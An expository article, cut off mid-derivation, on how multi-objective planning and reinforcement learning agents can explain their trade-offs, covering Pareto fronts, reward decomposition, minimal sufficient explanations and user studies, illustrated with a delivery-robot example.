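# How multi-objective planning and reinforcement learning agents can explain their trade-offs

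## Agents with several objectives and the questions people ask about their choices

Multi-objective planning and multi-objective reinforcement learning are branches of artificial intelligence in which agents make a series of decisions in pursuit of several goals. A planner computes what to do from a model of its surroundings, while a reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error from the rewards that follow its actions. The goals usually compete. For example, the operator of a dam wants electricity, water for irrigation and a low risk of flooding, but storing more water for crops raises the flood risk. No way of running the dam is best for all three goals, so the agent has to choose a trade-off, and the people affected may want to know why it chose that one.

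### Policies and their values

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward or cost for each step. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the multi-objective version, which differs only in that the reward is a vector with one number for each of $d \geq 2$ objectives.

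$$\mathbf{R}: S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}^d$$

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It is deterministic if it specifies one action and stochastic if it selects randomly among several, in which case $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. A non-stationary policy also depends on what has happened so far, such as how much reward the agent has already collected.

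An agent that follows a policy receives a sequence of reward vectors $\mathbf{r}_1, \mathbf{r}_2, \dots$ The value vector of the policy is the expected total of that sequence, with each objective kept separate:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_{t+1} \;\middle|\; \pi, \mu\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states, and the discount factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Expected" means averaged over all possible random outcomes.

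A robot with a destination and some costs to keep down calls for a slightly different form, without the discount. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, consider a robot that crosses a building and has to be quick, avoid bumping into obstacles and keep out of private areas. If $c_i(s,a)$ is the expected cost of one step on objective $i$, the total from state $s$ onwards is

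$$J_i^{\pi}(s) = c_i(s,\pi(s)) + \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\, J_i^{\pi}(s')$$

which is the cost of the next step plus the expected cost of everything after it. Smaller is now better, and the other definitions carry over with the signs flipped.

With one objective, any two policies are comparable: one has the higher value, or they tie. With several, policy $\pi$ may be better on one objective and $\pi'$ on another. What survives is a weaker comparison, Pareto dominance:

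$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \succ_P \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \iff (\forall i: V_i^{\pi} \geq V_i^{\pi'}) \land (\exists i: V_i^{\pi} > V_i^{\pi'})$$

In words, $\pi$ is at least as good on every objective and better on one. A policy is Pareto-optimal when no other policy dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of value vectors of all Pareto-optimal policies:

$$PF = \{\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \mid \nexists\, \pi' : \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \succ_P \mathbf{V}^{\pi}\}$$

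The front usually has many members, and nothing in the MDP says which to take. The commonest way to decide is to give each objective a weight and add everything into a single score:

$$u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \sum_i w_i V_i^{\pi}$$

The weights are positive and by convention sum to 1. This method, called linear scalarisation, is practical because it turns the problem into an ordinary single-objective MDP. Standard algorithms can solve that MDP, and at least one optimal policy is deterministic and stationary.

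### Four routes for a delivery robot

A simplified version of the building robot, with two objectives and invented numbers, illustrates the definitions. The robot must deliver a parcel by one of four routes. Its planner scores each route as the minutes it takes plus $k$ times the expected number of collisions, so one collision counts as much as $k$ minutes.

| Route | Minutes | Expected collisions | Cost at k = 5 | Cost at k = 10 |
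|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.8 | 9 | 13 |
| B | 8 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 13 |
| C | 10 | 0.1 | 10.5 | 11 |
| D | 11 | 0.6 | 14 | 17 |

Each route is a deterministic policy, and its pair of numbers is its value vector. Route A's expected 0.8 collisions per trip means about eight collisions in ten trips.

Route C dominates route D because it is quicker and has fewer collisions, so D can be ruled out whatever anyone's priorities are. Routes A, B and C make up the Pareto front. From A to B to C, the routes take longer but have fewer collisions.

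A has a lower weighted total than C when $5 + 0.8k < 10 + 0.1k$, that is, when $k$ is below $5/0.7 \approx 7.14$. Above that, C has the lower total. The robot uses $k = 10$ (equivalent to weights of 1/11 for time and 10/11 for collisions, which sum to 1), so it takes C.

Route B is Pareto-optimal, but no value of $k$ selects it, because it beats C only when $k$ is below 5 and beats A only when $k$ is above 10. It comes closest at the threshold of 7.14, where A and C tie at a weighted total of about 10.71 and B's total is 11.57. A Pareto-optimal policy is supported if it is best under at least one choice of weights, so A and C are supported and B is unsupported. On a chart of minutes against collisions, B lies on the worse side of the straight line from A to C. At eight minutes the line passes through 0.38 collisions, and B has 0.5. Mixing A and C over repeated trips could achieve that 0.38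 on average, but this is little help to someone sending one parcel. Röpke (2026), in *Thinking in Trade-Offs*, gives a similar traffic-signal example in which linear weights can select only two of the three settings on the front.

This doesn't matter if people's preferences are a weighted sum of the objectives, because the supported policies then suffice. *From Intents to Actions* (2026) describes this part of the front, the convex coverage set, as the only part relevant to linear preferences, and *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) concludes that computing the whole front is often unnecessary. But Röpke cites studies of travel, health care and farming in which people's preferences are not linear. Preferences could be nonlinear here too. Someone who must have the parcel within nine minutes, and beyond that wants as few bumps as possible, should get B.

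A different formula, the weighted Tchebycheff score, can select B. It takes the best figure available on each objective separately, which is 5 minutes and 0.1 collisions, and measures how far each route falls short of those figures. It then multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and the larger result is the route's score. With a weight of 1 per minute and 10 per collision, A scores max(0, 7) = 7, B scores max(3, 4) = 4 and C scores max(5, 0) = 5. The lowest score is best, so the robot should take B, even though the same ten-to-one weighting sent it along C before. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) use a smoothed version of this score in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, because linear weights tend in practice to reach only the corner points of the front. The trade-off depends on the formula as well as the weights, so telling a person only that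 "collisions count ten times as much" is an incomplete explanation.

People can also choose the weights after training. A preference-conditioned policy is a single learned policy, usually a neural network, that takes the weights as an input along with the state, $\pi(a \mid s, \mathbf{w})$, and adjusts its behaviour to them. The common method, as Röpke describes it, is to modify a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm so that the network receives both inputs, and to train it on many weight vectors, often drawn at random. A delivery robot with such a policy would take A when someone set $k$ to 5 and C when they set it to 10, without retraining.

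Moving $k$ from 7 to 7.3 switches the route, but moving it from 8 to 100 has no effect. Kubo and colleagues prove that under their smoothed score the best value vector changes continuously with the preferences, provided that no weight comes too close to zero. The proof covers MDPs with finitely many states and actions in which the agent may randomise. It does not extend to the neural network they train afterwards, where smoothness is a design aim without a guarantee. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) also uses a single network to cover the front, including the concave parts where policies like B lie.

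### What a single score leaves out

Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that has run into and destroyed a vase, and whose owner asks why it did not swerve. If the robot has learned a single value that combines all its objectives, it can report that swerving would have lowered that value by 3.451, which does not help the owner understand the choice. A robot that has learned a separate value for each objective can explain that swerving would have reduced the risk to the vase to practically nothing but raised the chance of running into the family dog by 0.5%.

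The owner can now disagree in two ways. The agent may have overestimated the danger to the dog, in which case a value estimate is wrong and the agent needs better data. Or the estimate may be fine, but the owner would have accepted a small chance of inconveniencing the dog to save the vase. In that case the problem is in the utility function, the rule that turns the separate values into a preference, and the weights need to change.

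The delivery robot presents the same problem on a smaller scale. Route C has a weighted total of 11 and route A has 13, so C is better by 2. C takes 5 minutes longer but has 0.7 fewer collisions, which are worth 7 minutes at ten minutes per collision. Someone who works along route A might know that the boxes in the corridor went to storage last week, so the estimate of 0.8 collisions may be too high. If the true figure were below 0.6, A would have the lower total even at $k = 10$. Someone else might accept the estimate but think it absurd to give up ten minutes to avoid a nudge against a cardboard box. A person who knows only the two totals cannot raise either objection.

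People can also ask who chose the ten. In the workflow that Hayes and colleagues criticise, an engineer guesses a reward function, runs the agent, checks its behaviour and adjusts the numbers until the result seems acceptable. They call this semi-blind because the engineer sees only the trade-offs that happen to come up. Guessing is hard because outcomes need not change in proportion to the weights, so doubling the reward for power output may not double the power. The engineer also ends up making a decision that belongs to someone else, such as the government in the case of a reservoir, and those affected, such as the person waiting an extra five minutes for a parcel, probably don't know that $k$ exists.

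Anyone who questions an agent's choice afterwards needs the separate values for each objective, even if a single scalar reward was enough to make the choice. Some researchers hold that a scalar reward is always enough. It may well be enough for choosing what to do, if somebody knows the right weights in advance and a weighted sum captures the preferences.

### Why this and not that

Suppose the recipient asks why the robot took route C, and the robot answers that C had the lowest cost. This is true, but she would get the same answer whether she had expected A, B or D, and with $k$ at 5 the robot could have given the same reason for taking A. The answer restates the planner's rule for choosing a route without explaining how the routes differed.

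*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys what philosophers and psychologists know about how people explain things to each other. One of its main findings is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask "why P?" generally mean "why P rather than Q?", even if they never mention Q. Miller follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in calling P the fact and Q the foil. A contrastive explanation answers the question by comparing the fact with the foil.

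In his example, Elizabeth opened a door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer for someone who expected her to leave the door closed, but not for someone who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either action. A useful explanation has to cite something that separates the fact from the foil. "Because the parcel had to reach the third floor" doesn't do this when all four routes lead there.

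One choice can therefore need several explanations. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) notes that causes which explain a fact against one foil will not usually explain it against another. Among the four routes, C is better than D on both counts, so $k$ does not matter in that comparison. Compared with B, C takes two extra minutes and avoids 0.4 collisions, which is worthwhile for anyone whose $k$ is above 5. Compared with A, it takes five extra minutes and avoids 0.7 collisions, which is worthwhile only if $k$ is above 7.14. A recipient whose own $k$ is 6 should agree that C was better than B but object that A was better than C, so a single answer to "why C?" could not cover both comparisons for her.

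Contrastive answers also tend to be shorter. Lipton argues that they need only the difference between the two cases, whereas a complete explanation needs all the causes. In Miller's example, a program labels a picture as a beetle and someone asks why it isn't a spider. The program can answer that the animal has six legs, without mentioning wings or stingers. For an MDP, a contrastive answer can be far shorter than a complete one, because a full account of why a policy is optimal would have to cover every state and every alternative action. Miller also warns that two complete explanations side by side do not make a contrastive one, because someone still has to extract the difference.

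Van Bouwel and Weber, whose classification Miller reports, think that some why-questions have no foil, because people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity and want the whole causal chain. But most people who question a robot's route were surprised by it, which means they expected something else. Van Bouwel and Weber also distinguish contrasts between two properties of one thing, between two things, and between one thing at two times. The last kind seems especially relevant to robots. The answer to "Why C today, when it was A yesterday?" might be that a corridor is blocked or that somebody changed $k$, and the person asking would probably feel differently about the two.

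It is harder to find out what the person asking expected. Human listeners infer the foil from tone and context. A program given only "why C?" could interpret this as "why C rather than not C?", but Lipton shows that answering that question amounts to listing every cause, so the contrast no longer shortens the explanation. The program can instead ask the person for the foil or guess it. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) distinguishes a foil that represents the person's own thinking from the one that existing techniques commonly use, the closest alternative outcome that would change the decision. These foils can differ even when there are only four routes. Of the other two routes on the Pareto front, B is closer to C than A is in both minutes and collisions, but someone in a hurry probably had A in mind. A planner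 can also generate foils automatically from the Pareto front, as Sukkerd and colleagues' planner does.

Miller also notes that a justification shows why a decision is good but does not necessarily describe how it was made. If a planner chooses a route by adding up minutes and collisions and taking the minimum, comparing A with C both justifies the choice and describes how the planner made it. For a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, the same comparison may only justify the choice. It can show that C was a sensible route at $k = 10$ without identifying what in the network made the robot turn left.

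### Who asks, and about what

The recipient who watches the robot turn left at a junction may ask why it took that action. Answering requires the values of going left and going right on each objective. She may instead ask why the robot chose this policy for the whole route, which requires comparing complete policies. Sukkerd and colleagues use this distinction to separate their own work from earlier methods that explain one action at a time. She may also ask why the robot didn't choose an alternative she has in mind. Miller quotes a version of this question from research on planning: "Why didn't you do something else (that I would have done)?" The robot should tell her whether her alternative is impossible, dominated like D, or reasonable but outweighed.

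The person who sets the weights, such as the building manager, has questions before the robot moves. The first is which goals the robot can meet together. If the manager asks for a delivery in under six minutes with fewer than 0.5 collisions, no route meets both demands, and it would help to be told so. The next question is which policy to pick, which is easy with only A, B and C but hard with hundreds of policies and six objectives. Hayes and colleagues use the term "decision support" for the scenario in which the agent computes a set of policies and a person selects one without writing down a utility function. In another of their scenarios, the agent asks the person about preferences while it is still learning. In a third, the preferences change over time, as they do when a new government inherits a plan for buying military equipment.

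Developers tend to ask which behaviour in a learned policy causes its trade-off. A robot may average 0.1 collisions because it avoids the loading bay, or because it drives at half speed everywhere. Both policies can have the same value vector, but only in the second case could the developer save time by letting the robot speed up where the floor is clear.

Any of these people may find that the agent chose correctly by its own weights but that those weights are wrong for them, or that an objective is missing. Hayes and colleagues describe a traffic controller that treats pollution as a single total. Someone then sees on a map of the results that a school is getting too much of it. The remedy is to split the objective in two, because no weight on total pollution would protect the school in particular.

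Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether explanations helped people detect wrong weights. They gave 99 online participants weights for delay, collisions and intrusiveness, showed them routes that the robot proposed, and asked whether each was the best available under those weights. For half of the routes, the planner had used different weights. All the participants saw the route's expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, and about half of them also saw it contrasted with alternatives. The contrasts multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 3.8 (95% interval 2.0 to 7.1). Mismatches were harder to judge than matches, yet participants were about equally confident in both cases. The coefficients of the fitted model imply that a typical participant recognised a mismatch about 44% of the time without the contrasts, which is worse than chance, and about 75% of the time with them. So people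 needed to see the alternatives as well as the route's own values. The participants also had the advantage of being given the weights, whereas an ordinary recipient may discover her own $k$ only when she hears that the robot used five minutes of her time to avoid 0.7 of a collision.

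## Explaining a single action by its value on each objective

When the delivery robot turns right at a junction and the recipient asks why it didn't turn left, the most direct answer compares the two turns on each objective. The robot can give that answer only if it kept the objectives separate during learning. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) showed how an agent can keep them separate and still choose actions by a single total. Researchers had already split rewards into parts to speed up learning, but Juozapaitis and colleagues did it to explain decisions.

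### Splitting the value of an action

Many reinforcement learning agents choose actions with an action-value function, or Q-function. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected total reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. In reward decomposition, the designer lists a set $C$ of reward components, and the agent learns a separate Q-function for each. The overall value is their sum:

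$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The agent takes the action with the highest sum, as an ordinary agent would. To explain why it preferred $a$ to $b$, a program subtracts one set of values from the other:

$$\Delta_c(s,a,b) = Q_c(s,a) - Q_c(s,b)$$

A positive difference is a reason to choose $a$ over $b$, and a negative one is a reason to choose $b$. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the full list of differences a reward difference explanation and draw it as a bar chart.

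Suppose the robot now has four objectives, and compare a right turn with a left turn (the numbers are again invented):

| Objective | Expected effect of turning right | Weight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0.4 fewer | 10 per collision | +4 |
| Privacy | 0.6 fewer entries into private areas | 5 per entry | +3 |
| Battery | 2 percentage points less charge used | 0.5 per point | +1 |
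| Time | 5 minutes longer | 1 per minute | −5 |

The differences add up to +3, so the robot turns right. Juozapaitis and colleagues add the components directly, so the components already include any weights. A bar of +4 for collisions could come from 0.4 collisions at ten minutes each or from 0.8 at five minutes each. A reader who doubts the estimate or objects to the weight therefore needs the two middle columns as well as the bar.

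### Why all the components need the same policy

It might seem natural to let each component learn on its own. The collision component would learn how to avoid collisions, the time component how to be quick, and the agent would add up the results. An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), works in this way. After the agent takes action $a$, receives reward $r_c$ and arrives in state $s'$, HRA moves $Q_c(s,a)$ towards

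$$r_c + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_c(s',a')$$

so each component assumes that the agent will next do whatever is best for that component. But the agent can take only one action at a time. If it can go left for a gold bar worth 10 or right for a treasure worth 15, but not both, HRA values the fork at 25 when the most it can get is 15. In general the sum of the separate maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the sum, and the two are equal only if a single action is best for every component.

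The corrected version, decomposed reward Q-learning, first finds the action that is best overall and then uses it in every component's update:

$$a^{+} = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_{c} Q_c(s',a'), \qquad Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\left[r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^{+})\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Each $Q_c$ now estimates how much of component $c$ the agent will collect under the policy it actually follows. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that these estimates converge to the correct values for the optimal policy if the agent stores its values in a table, tries every action in every state infinitely often and reduces its learning rate at a suitable pace. Their neural-network version has no such guarantee.

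They compared the methods in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure, for which they could compute the exact values. The corrected method learned the optimal policy and almost exact component values. HRA's values stayed far off, and its agent, standing directly below the treasure, walked into a wall until the episode ended, without taking the treasure or fetching the gold. They could see the reason in the decomposed values. Stepping up would end the episode with the treasure alone, but HRA credited every other move with both the treasure and some gold, because the gold component's value was based on fetching the gold next and the treasure component's value on taking the treasure next.

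### The shortest sufficient list of reasons

Four bars are easy to read. The video game Dota 2, which Juozapaitis and colleagues mention, has a reward with more than ten parts, and most of them may hardly matter to a given choice. They therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the critical reasons on each side. It begins with the total disadvantage $d$ of the chosen action:

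$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0} |\Delta_c|, \qquad \text{MSX}^{+} = \arg\min_{M \subseteq C} |M| \;\text{ such that } \sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c > d$$

$\text{MSX}^{+}$ is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. If several sets of that size qualify, $\text{MSX}^{+}$ is the one with the largest sum. A program can find it by adding advantages from the largest down until their sum exceeds $d$.

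At the junction, $d$ is 5. The +4 for collisions is too small alone, but adding the +3 for privacy gives 7, so $\text{MSX}^{+}$ is {collisions, privacy}. Collisions and battery together would reach only 5, which does not exceed $d$. The robot can therefore leave out the battery and say that it turned right because fewer collisions and fewer intrusions together outweigh the delay.

The negative side shows why the robot needs both reasons. It uses the sum of $\text{MSX}^{+}$ without its smallest member:

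$$v = \sum_{c \in \text{MSX}^{+}} \Delta_c - \min_{c \in \text{MSX}^{+}} \Delta_c, \qquad \text{MSX}^{-} = \arg\min_{M \subseteq C} |M| \;\text{ such that } \sum_{c \in M} -\Delta_c > v$$

Here $v = 7 - 3 = 4$, and the delay of 5 exceeds it, so $\text{MSX}^{-}$ is {time}. Without the gain in privacy, the gain on collisions would not have made up for the delay.

When every difference is positive, the definitions do not produce two empty sets, although Juozapaitis and colleagues write that they do. In this case $d$ is 0 and the empty set also sums to 0, which is not greater than $d$, so the formula for $\text{MSX}^{+}$ selects the largest advantage. No set satisfies the condition for $\text{MSX}^{-}$. $\text{MSX}^{-}$ can also fail to exist when there is a disadvantage. Suppose the designer splits collisions into those in corridors and those in lifts, worth +2 each. $\text{MSX}^{+}$ then needs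 three members (3, 2 and 2), so $v$ is 5. The only disadvantage is also 5, so no set exceeds $v$. Changing "greater than $v$" to "at least $v$" fixes the definition of $\text{MSX}^{-}$ in both cases. The collision example also shows that the length of an explanation depends on how finely the designer divided the reward, even if the robot's behaviour is the same.

Both long and short bars can be useful to developers. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that their trained agents' choices depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, which are extra rewards that designers add to guide learning, here for things like low speed and closeness to the landing pad. The crash penalty hardly affected the decision, even near the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most.

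### Proving that a recommendation is the best one

Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, used a similar idea ten years earlier. A factored MDP describes each state by a list of variables, such as the courses a student has passed and the current term. Their method looks for the fewest facts that prove the recommended action better than every alternative, rather than comparing two actions.

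The facts are about how often things happen. The occupancy frequency $\lambda_i$ is the expected number of times that the policy will reach a situation $i$, which brings reward $r_i$. Adding up frequency times reward over all the situations gives the value of the policy. An explanation that mentions only the first $k$ terms assumes the worst about the rest, by replacing each omitted reward with the lowest value it could have, $\underline{r}_i$:

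$$V_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{i \leq k} \lambda_i r_i + \sum_{i > k} \lambda_i \underline{r}_i$$

The explanation is sufficient if $V_{\text{MSE}}$ is still higher than the value of every other action. The program sorts the terms by $\lambda_i(r_i - \underline{r}_i)$, the amount each adds to $V_{\text{MSE}}$ when the explanation mentions it, and includes terms from largest to smallest until the explanation is sufficient.

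Suppose a student earns 10 points for finishing the degree, 4 for covering the required subject areas, and nothing for failing at either. The recommended courses give her a 0.86 chance of finishing and a 0.9 chance of covering the areas, so their value is 8.6 + 3.6 = 12.2. If the next-best courses are worth 8, the chance of finishing is enough to justify the recommendation, because 8.6 exceeds 8 even if she earns nothing else. If the next-best courses are worth 9, the explanation has to include both chances.

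Most explanations were short. In a course-advising problem based on the records of 14,000 students, 134 of 182 explanations needed one term and the rest needed two. In a second problem, about prompting people with dementia as they washed their hands, 382 explanations needed between two and six terms out of a possible 19. Explanations tended to be longer when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best.

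Khan and colleagues then showed 37 computer science students three of the system's explanations each. In 59% of cases the students said they could understand the explanation without further information. They initially disagreed with 26 of the 111 recommendations and changed their minds about nine after reading the explanation. Most of the remaining disagreements concerned things the model left out, such as the student's interests, so no explanation of the model could have resolved them.

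Students also kept asking why the recommended action was better than the one they preferred. The original format could not answer this because it gave only the facts in favour of the recommendation. Khan and colleagues responded by reporting the same terms for the student's preferred action. But those terms are the ones that favour the recommendation, so they may still omit what the student would gain from her own choice. Juozapaitis and colleagues include the disadvantages and use the values the agent predicted for them instead of assuming the worst. This usually makes their explanations shorter, but each one compares only two actions.

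### What people learned from the bars

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward decomposition on 124 people at Oregon State University who had not studied computer science or taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four objects, and participants predicted its choice, then saw what it did. One group saw nothing more. A second saw bars for six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. A third saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affected the agent's values, and a fourth saw both. At the end, all participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

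People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored higher than those who saw no reward bars (p = 0.012). But neither explanation alone significantly improved scores over the control group, so the study is stronger evidence for combining reward bars with saliency maps than for using reward bars alone.

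Results for prediction were worse. No group improved over the 14 decisions. At three of them, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the control group was the most accurate. Some participants tried to account for everything they had seen, when picking the enemy with the lowest health would have given the right answer. At another decision, everyone who had only reward bars was wrong, apparently because the choice depended on the importance the agent gave to its own health, which the saliency maps made easier to see. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

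*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) added measurements of effort from the same experiment. People who saw reward bars reported more mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007, with a moderate effect size of 0.54). This is a reason to show fewer bars, though the experiment did not test minimal sufficient explanations.

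### When the values behind the bars are wrong

In that experiment, the agent's bars showed heavy predicted losses from damage to friendly forts, even for actions that attacked enemies, although the trained agent attacked friends only when it had no other option. Anderson and colleagues traced this "paranoia" to the learning algorithm, SARSA. During training, the agent sometimes explored by acting at random, and some of its random actions hit friendly forts. SARSA includes the losses from such accidents in its values, so the values still reflected them after the exploration stopped.

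Only eight of the 124 participants noticed the error, and all eight had seen reward bars. The bars made the error possible to find, but most people who saw them missed it. Someone who trusted the bars would have concluded that the agent was giving up points to protect its friends from a danger that no longer existed.

Decomposed Q-learning avoids this error because it learns the values of the policy without the random actions, but other errors remain possible. In Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues saw HRA predict huge positive values for components that could only be negative, such as the penalty for speed. They found that the Adam optimiser, a standard algorithm for adjusting neural networks, could push such values slightly above zero early in training, and that later updates amplified the mistake.

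An agent can also choose well while its explanation is wrong. Suppose the true differences at the junction are +1 for collisions and +6 for privacy, but the robot has learned +4 and +3. The total is still +3, so the robot still turns right. But the correct minimal explanation is privacy alone, since 6 exceeds 5, whereas the robot would cite collisions as its main reason. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that the bars are accurate. A developer with a simulator can check them more directly by forcing each turn many times, letting the policy continue, and comparing the average totals on each objective with the learned values.

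### When the rewards arrive

Even an accurate bar combines everything that will happen after the action. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, extend reward decomposition by splitting each component over time as well. If $R_{h,c}(s,a)$ is the expected reward on component $c$ at $h$ steps after the action, then

$$Q_c(s,a) = \sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h R_{h,c}(s,a)$$

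The method learns the individual terms from experience for both chosen and rejected actions. The recipient could then see whether the 0.4 collisions the robot avoids would have happened at the next corner or outside her door.

An explanation can list only a finite number of steps, $H$. If each reward lies between −1 and 1, the omitted steps can change the value by at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.9 and 40 steps, this bound is about 0.15. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is still about 37 after 100 steps and takes about 460 steps to fall below 1. The actual difference may be much smaller, but an agent that plans far ahead may need a very long chart.

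Some evidence suggests that people find such forecasts hard to use. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Ms. Pacman with four different goals and asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. One explanation was a forecast of the agent's total reward at each of the next 40 steps. People who saw it were right 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of this gain came from the goal of losing a life, the only one with negative rewards. People identified that goal 50.5% of the time and the other three about 30% of the time on average. People who instead saw video clips of the agent in similar situations were right 53% of the time.

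The forecast did not split the reward by objective, so this study did not test Ruggeri and colleagues' method. But Towers and colleagues also found that how well people thought they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. This weakens the evidence from the course-advising study, in which students rated their own understanding.

### The same weights and the same policy afterwards

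The recipient may accept every estimate but reject the weights. She can then reweight the bars herself, which helps a little. If she counts a collision as two minutes instead of ten, the difference for collisions falls from +4 to +0.8 and the total becomes −0.2, so she would prefer the left turn. But the values are still calculated on the assumption that the robot follows its old policy after the turn, and a robot with her weights would probably also act differently later on. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accounts for this with a function $Q(s,a,\mathbf{w})$ that gives the expected total on each objective for a state, an action and a set of weights. The robot could use such a function to show her both turns under her own weights. If her preferences are not a weighted sum at all, adding up the differences no longer gives the right choice.

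Keeping the policy fixed causes a more serious problem when she has a different route in mind. Take routes A and C from the earlier example, with time and collisions as the only objectives and $k$ at 10. Suppose A goes left at the first junction and C goes right. $Q(s,\text{left})$ is the value of turning left once and then following the robot's policy, which takes C. After half a minute on route A, before reaching any obstacles, the robot turns back, because continuing has a cost of 4.5 + 8 = 12.5, while going back and taking C has a cost of 0.5 + 11 = 11.5.

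The value for the left turn describes an 11-minute trip with 0.1 collisions, and the value for the right turn describes a 10-minute trip with equally many. The explanation is that turning right saves a minute and makes no difference to collisions. The numbers are correct, but they show no trade-off, and the recipient can't tell from them that route A would have brought her parcel five minutes sooner. Splitting the values over time would show her when the wasted minute occurs, but the robot would still turn back.

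*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) accordingly lists reward decomposition among the methods that explain a single action rather than a policy. It also describes 2023 work in which Rietz and colleagues combined reward decomposition with hierarchical reinforcement learning, where a high-level policy chooses among subtasks and low-level policies carry them out. If "take route A" were one of those subtasks and the robot had to finish it, the comparison would include the five minutes. This works only for alternatives the designer has already made into subtasks. For any other route, the robot has to evaluate a second complete policy.

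## Comparing the chosen policy with other Pareto-optimal policies

Sukkerd and colleagues' planner evaluates complete policies. After choosing a route, it searches for other Pareto-optimal routes that are better on some objective and reports what the robot would gain and lose by taking one of them. The recipient would find out that route A is five minutes quicker than route C but has 0.7 more expected collisions, which she could not learn from the values of a single turn. *Towards Explainable Multi-Objective Probabilistic Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2018) introduced the approach and demonstrated it on a mobile robot. Their 2020 paper added a full method for computing the alternatives and the experiment with 99 people.

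### Costs that people can recognise

A planner can explain a cost only if it has a record of what the cost measures. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore require the designer to describe the problem in more detail than planning alone needs. Each location has an attribute for the kind of area it lies in (public, semi-private or private), and each move has attributes for its distance and the density of obstacles along it. A function $QA_i(s,a)$ (QA for "quality attribute", a term from software engineering) uses these attributes to calculate how much of objective $i$ the robot should expect from one step. The designer also supplies the everyday words for each objective.

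The wording of an explanation depends on the kind of quantity it describes. Collisions are events, so the robot reports how many to expect. Travel time has a standard unit, so it reports minutes. Intrusiveness has no unit, so the designer has to make up a scale, such as a penalty of 0 for each public area the robot enters, 1 for a semi-private one and 3 for a private one. The planner can add these penalties up, but the recipient wouldn't know what a total of 2 meant. The robot instead reports how often each level occurs, for example that it expects to be non-intrusive at five locations and somewhat intrusive at two.

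These counts are easier to understand than a total penalty, but they don't show the penalty for each kind of area. On the scale above, entering three semi-private areas is as bad as entering one private office. Someone who thinks entering the private office is far worse cannot tell from the counts that the planner treats the two as equally bad. The penalties are in effect another set of weights within a single objective.

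The explanation starts with the chosen route's expected values. For each objective, it then either states that no other policy would do better or fills in a template with an alternative that would. For routes C and A, the completed template would read roughly as follows:

> I could reduce the travel time by 5 minutes by taking route A instead, but this would increase the expected number of collisions by 0.7. I decided against it because the shorter time is not worth the extra collisions.

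The program draws both routes on a map, since a route is hard to describe in words. The template's last sentence is accurate as a justification for C, because A has a higher weighted total, but it could mislead readers about how the planner chose C. The planner minimised that total and found A only in a second search, after choosing C, so it did not choose C by comparing it with A.

### The search for an alternative

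To find an alternative that improves objective $i$, the planner needs an upper limit $\theta_i$ that is lower than the chosen policy's value on that objective. It then solves the MDP again with this limit and a modified cost:

$$C^{(i)}(s,a) = \sum_{j \neq i} k_j C_j(s,a) + k_i' C_i(s,a), \qquad J_i^{\pi}(s_0) \leq \theta_i$$

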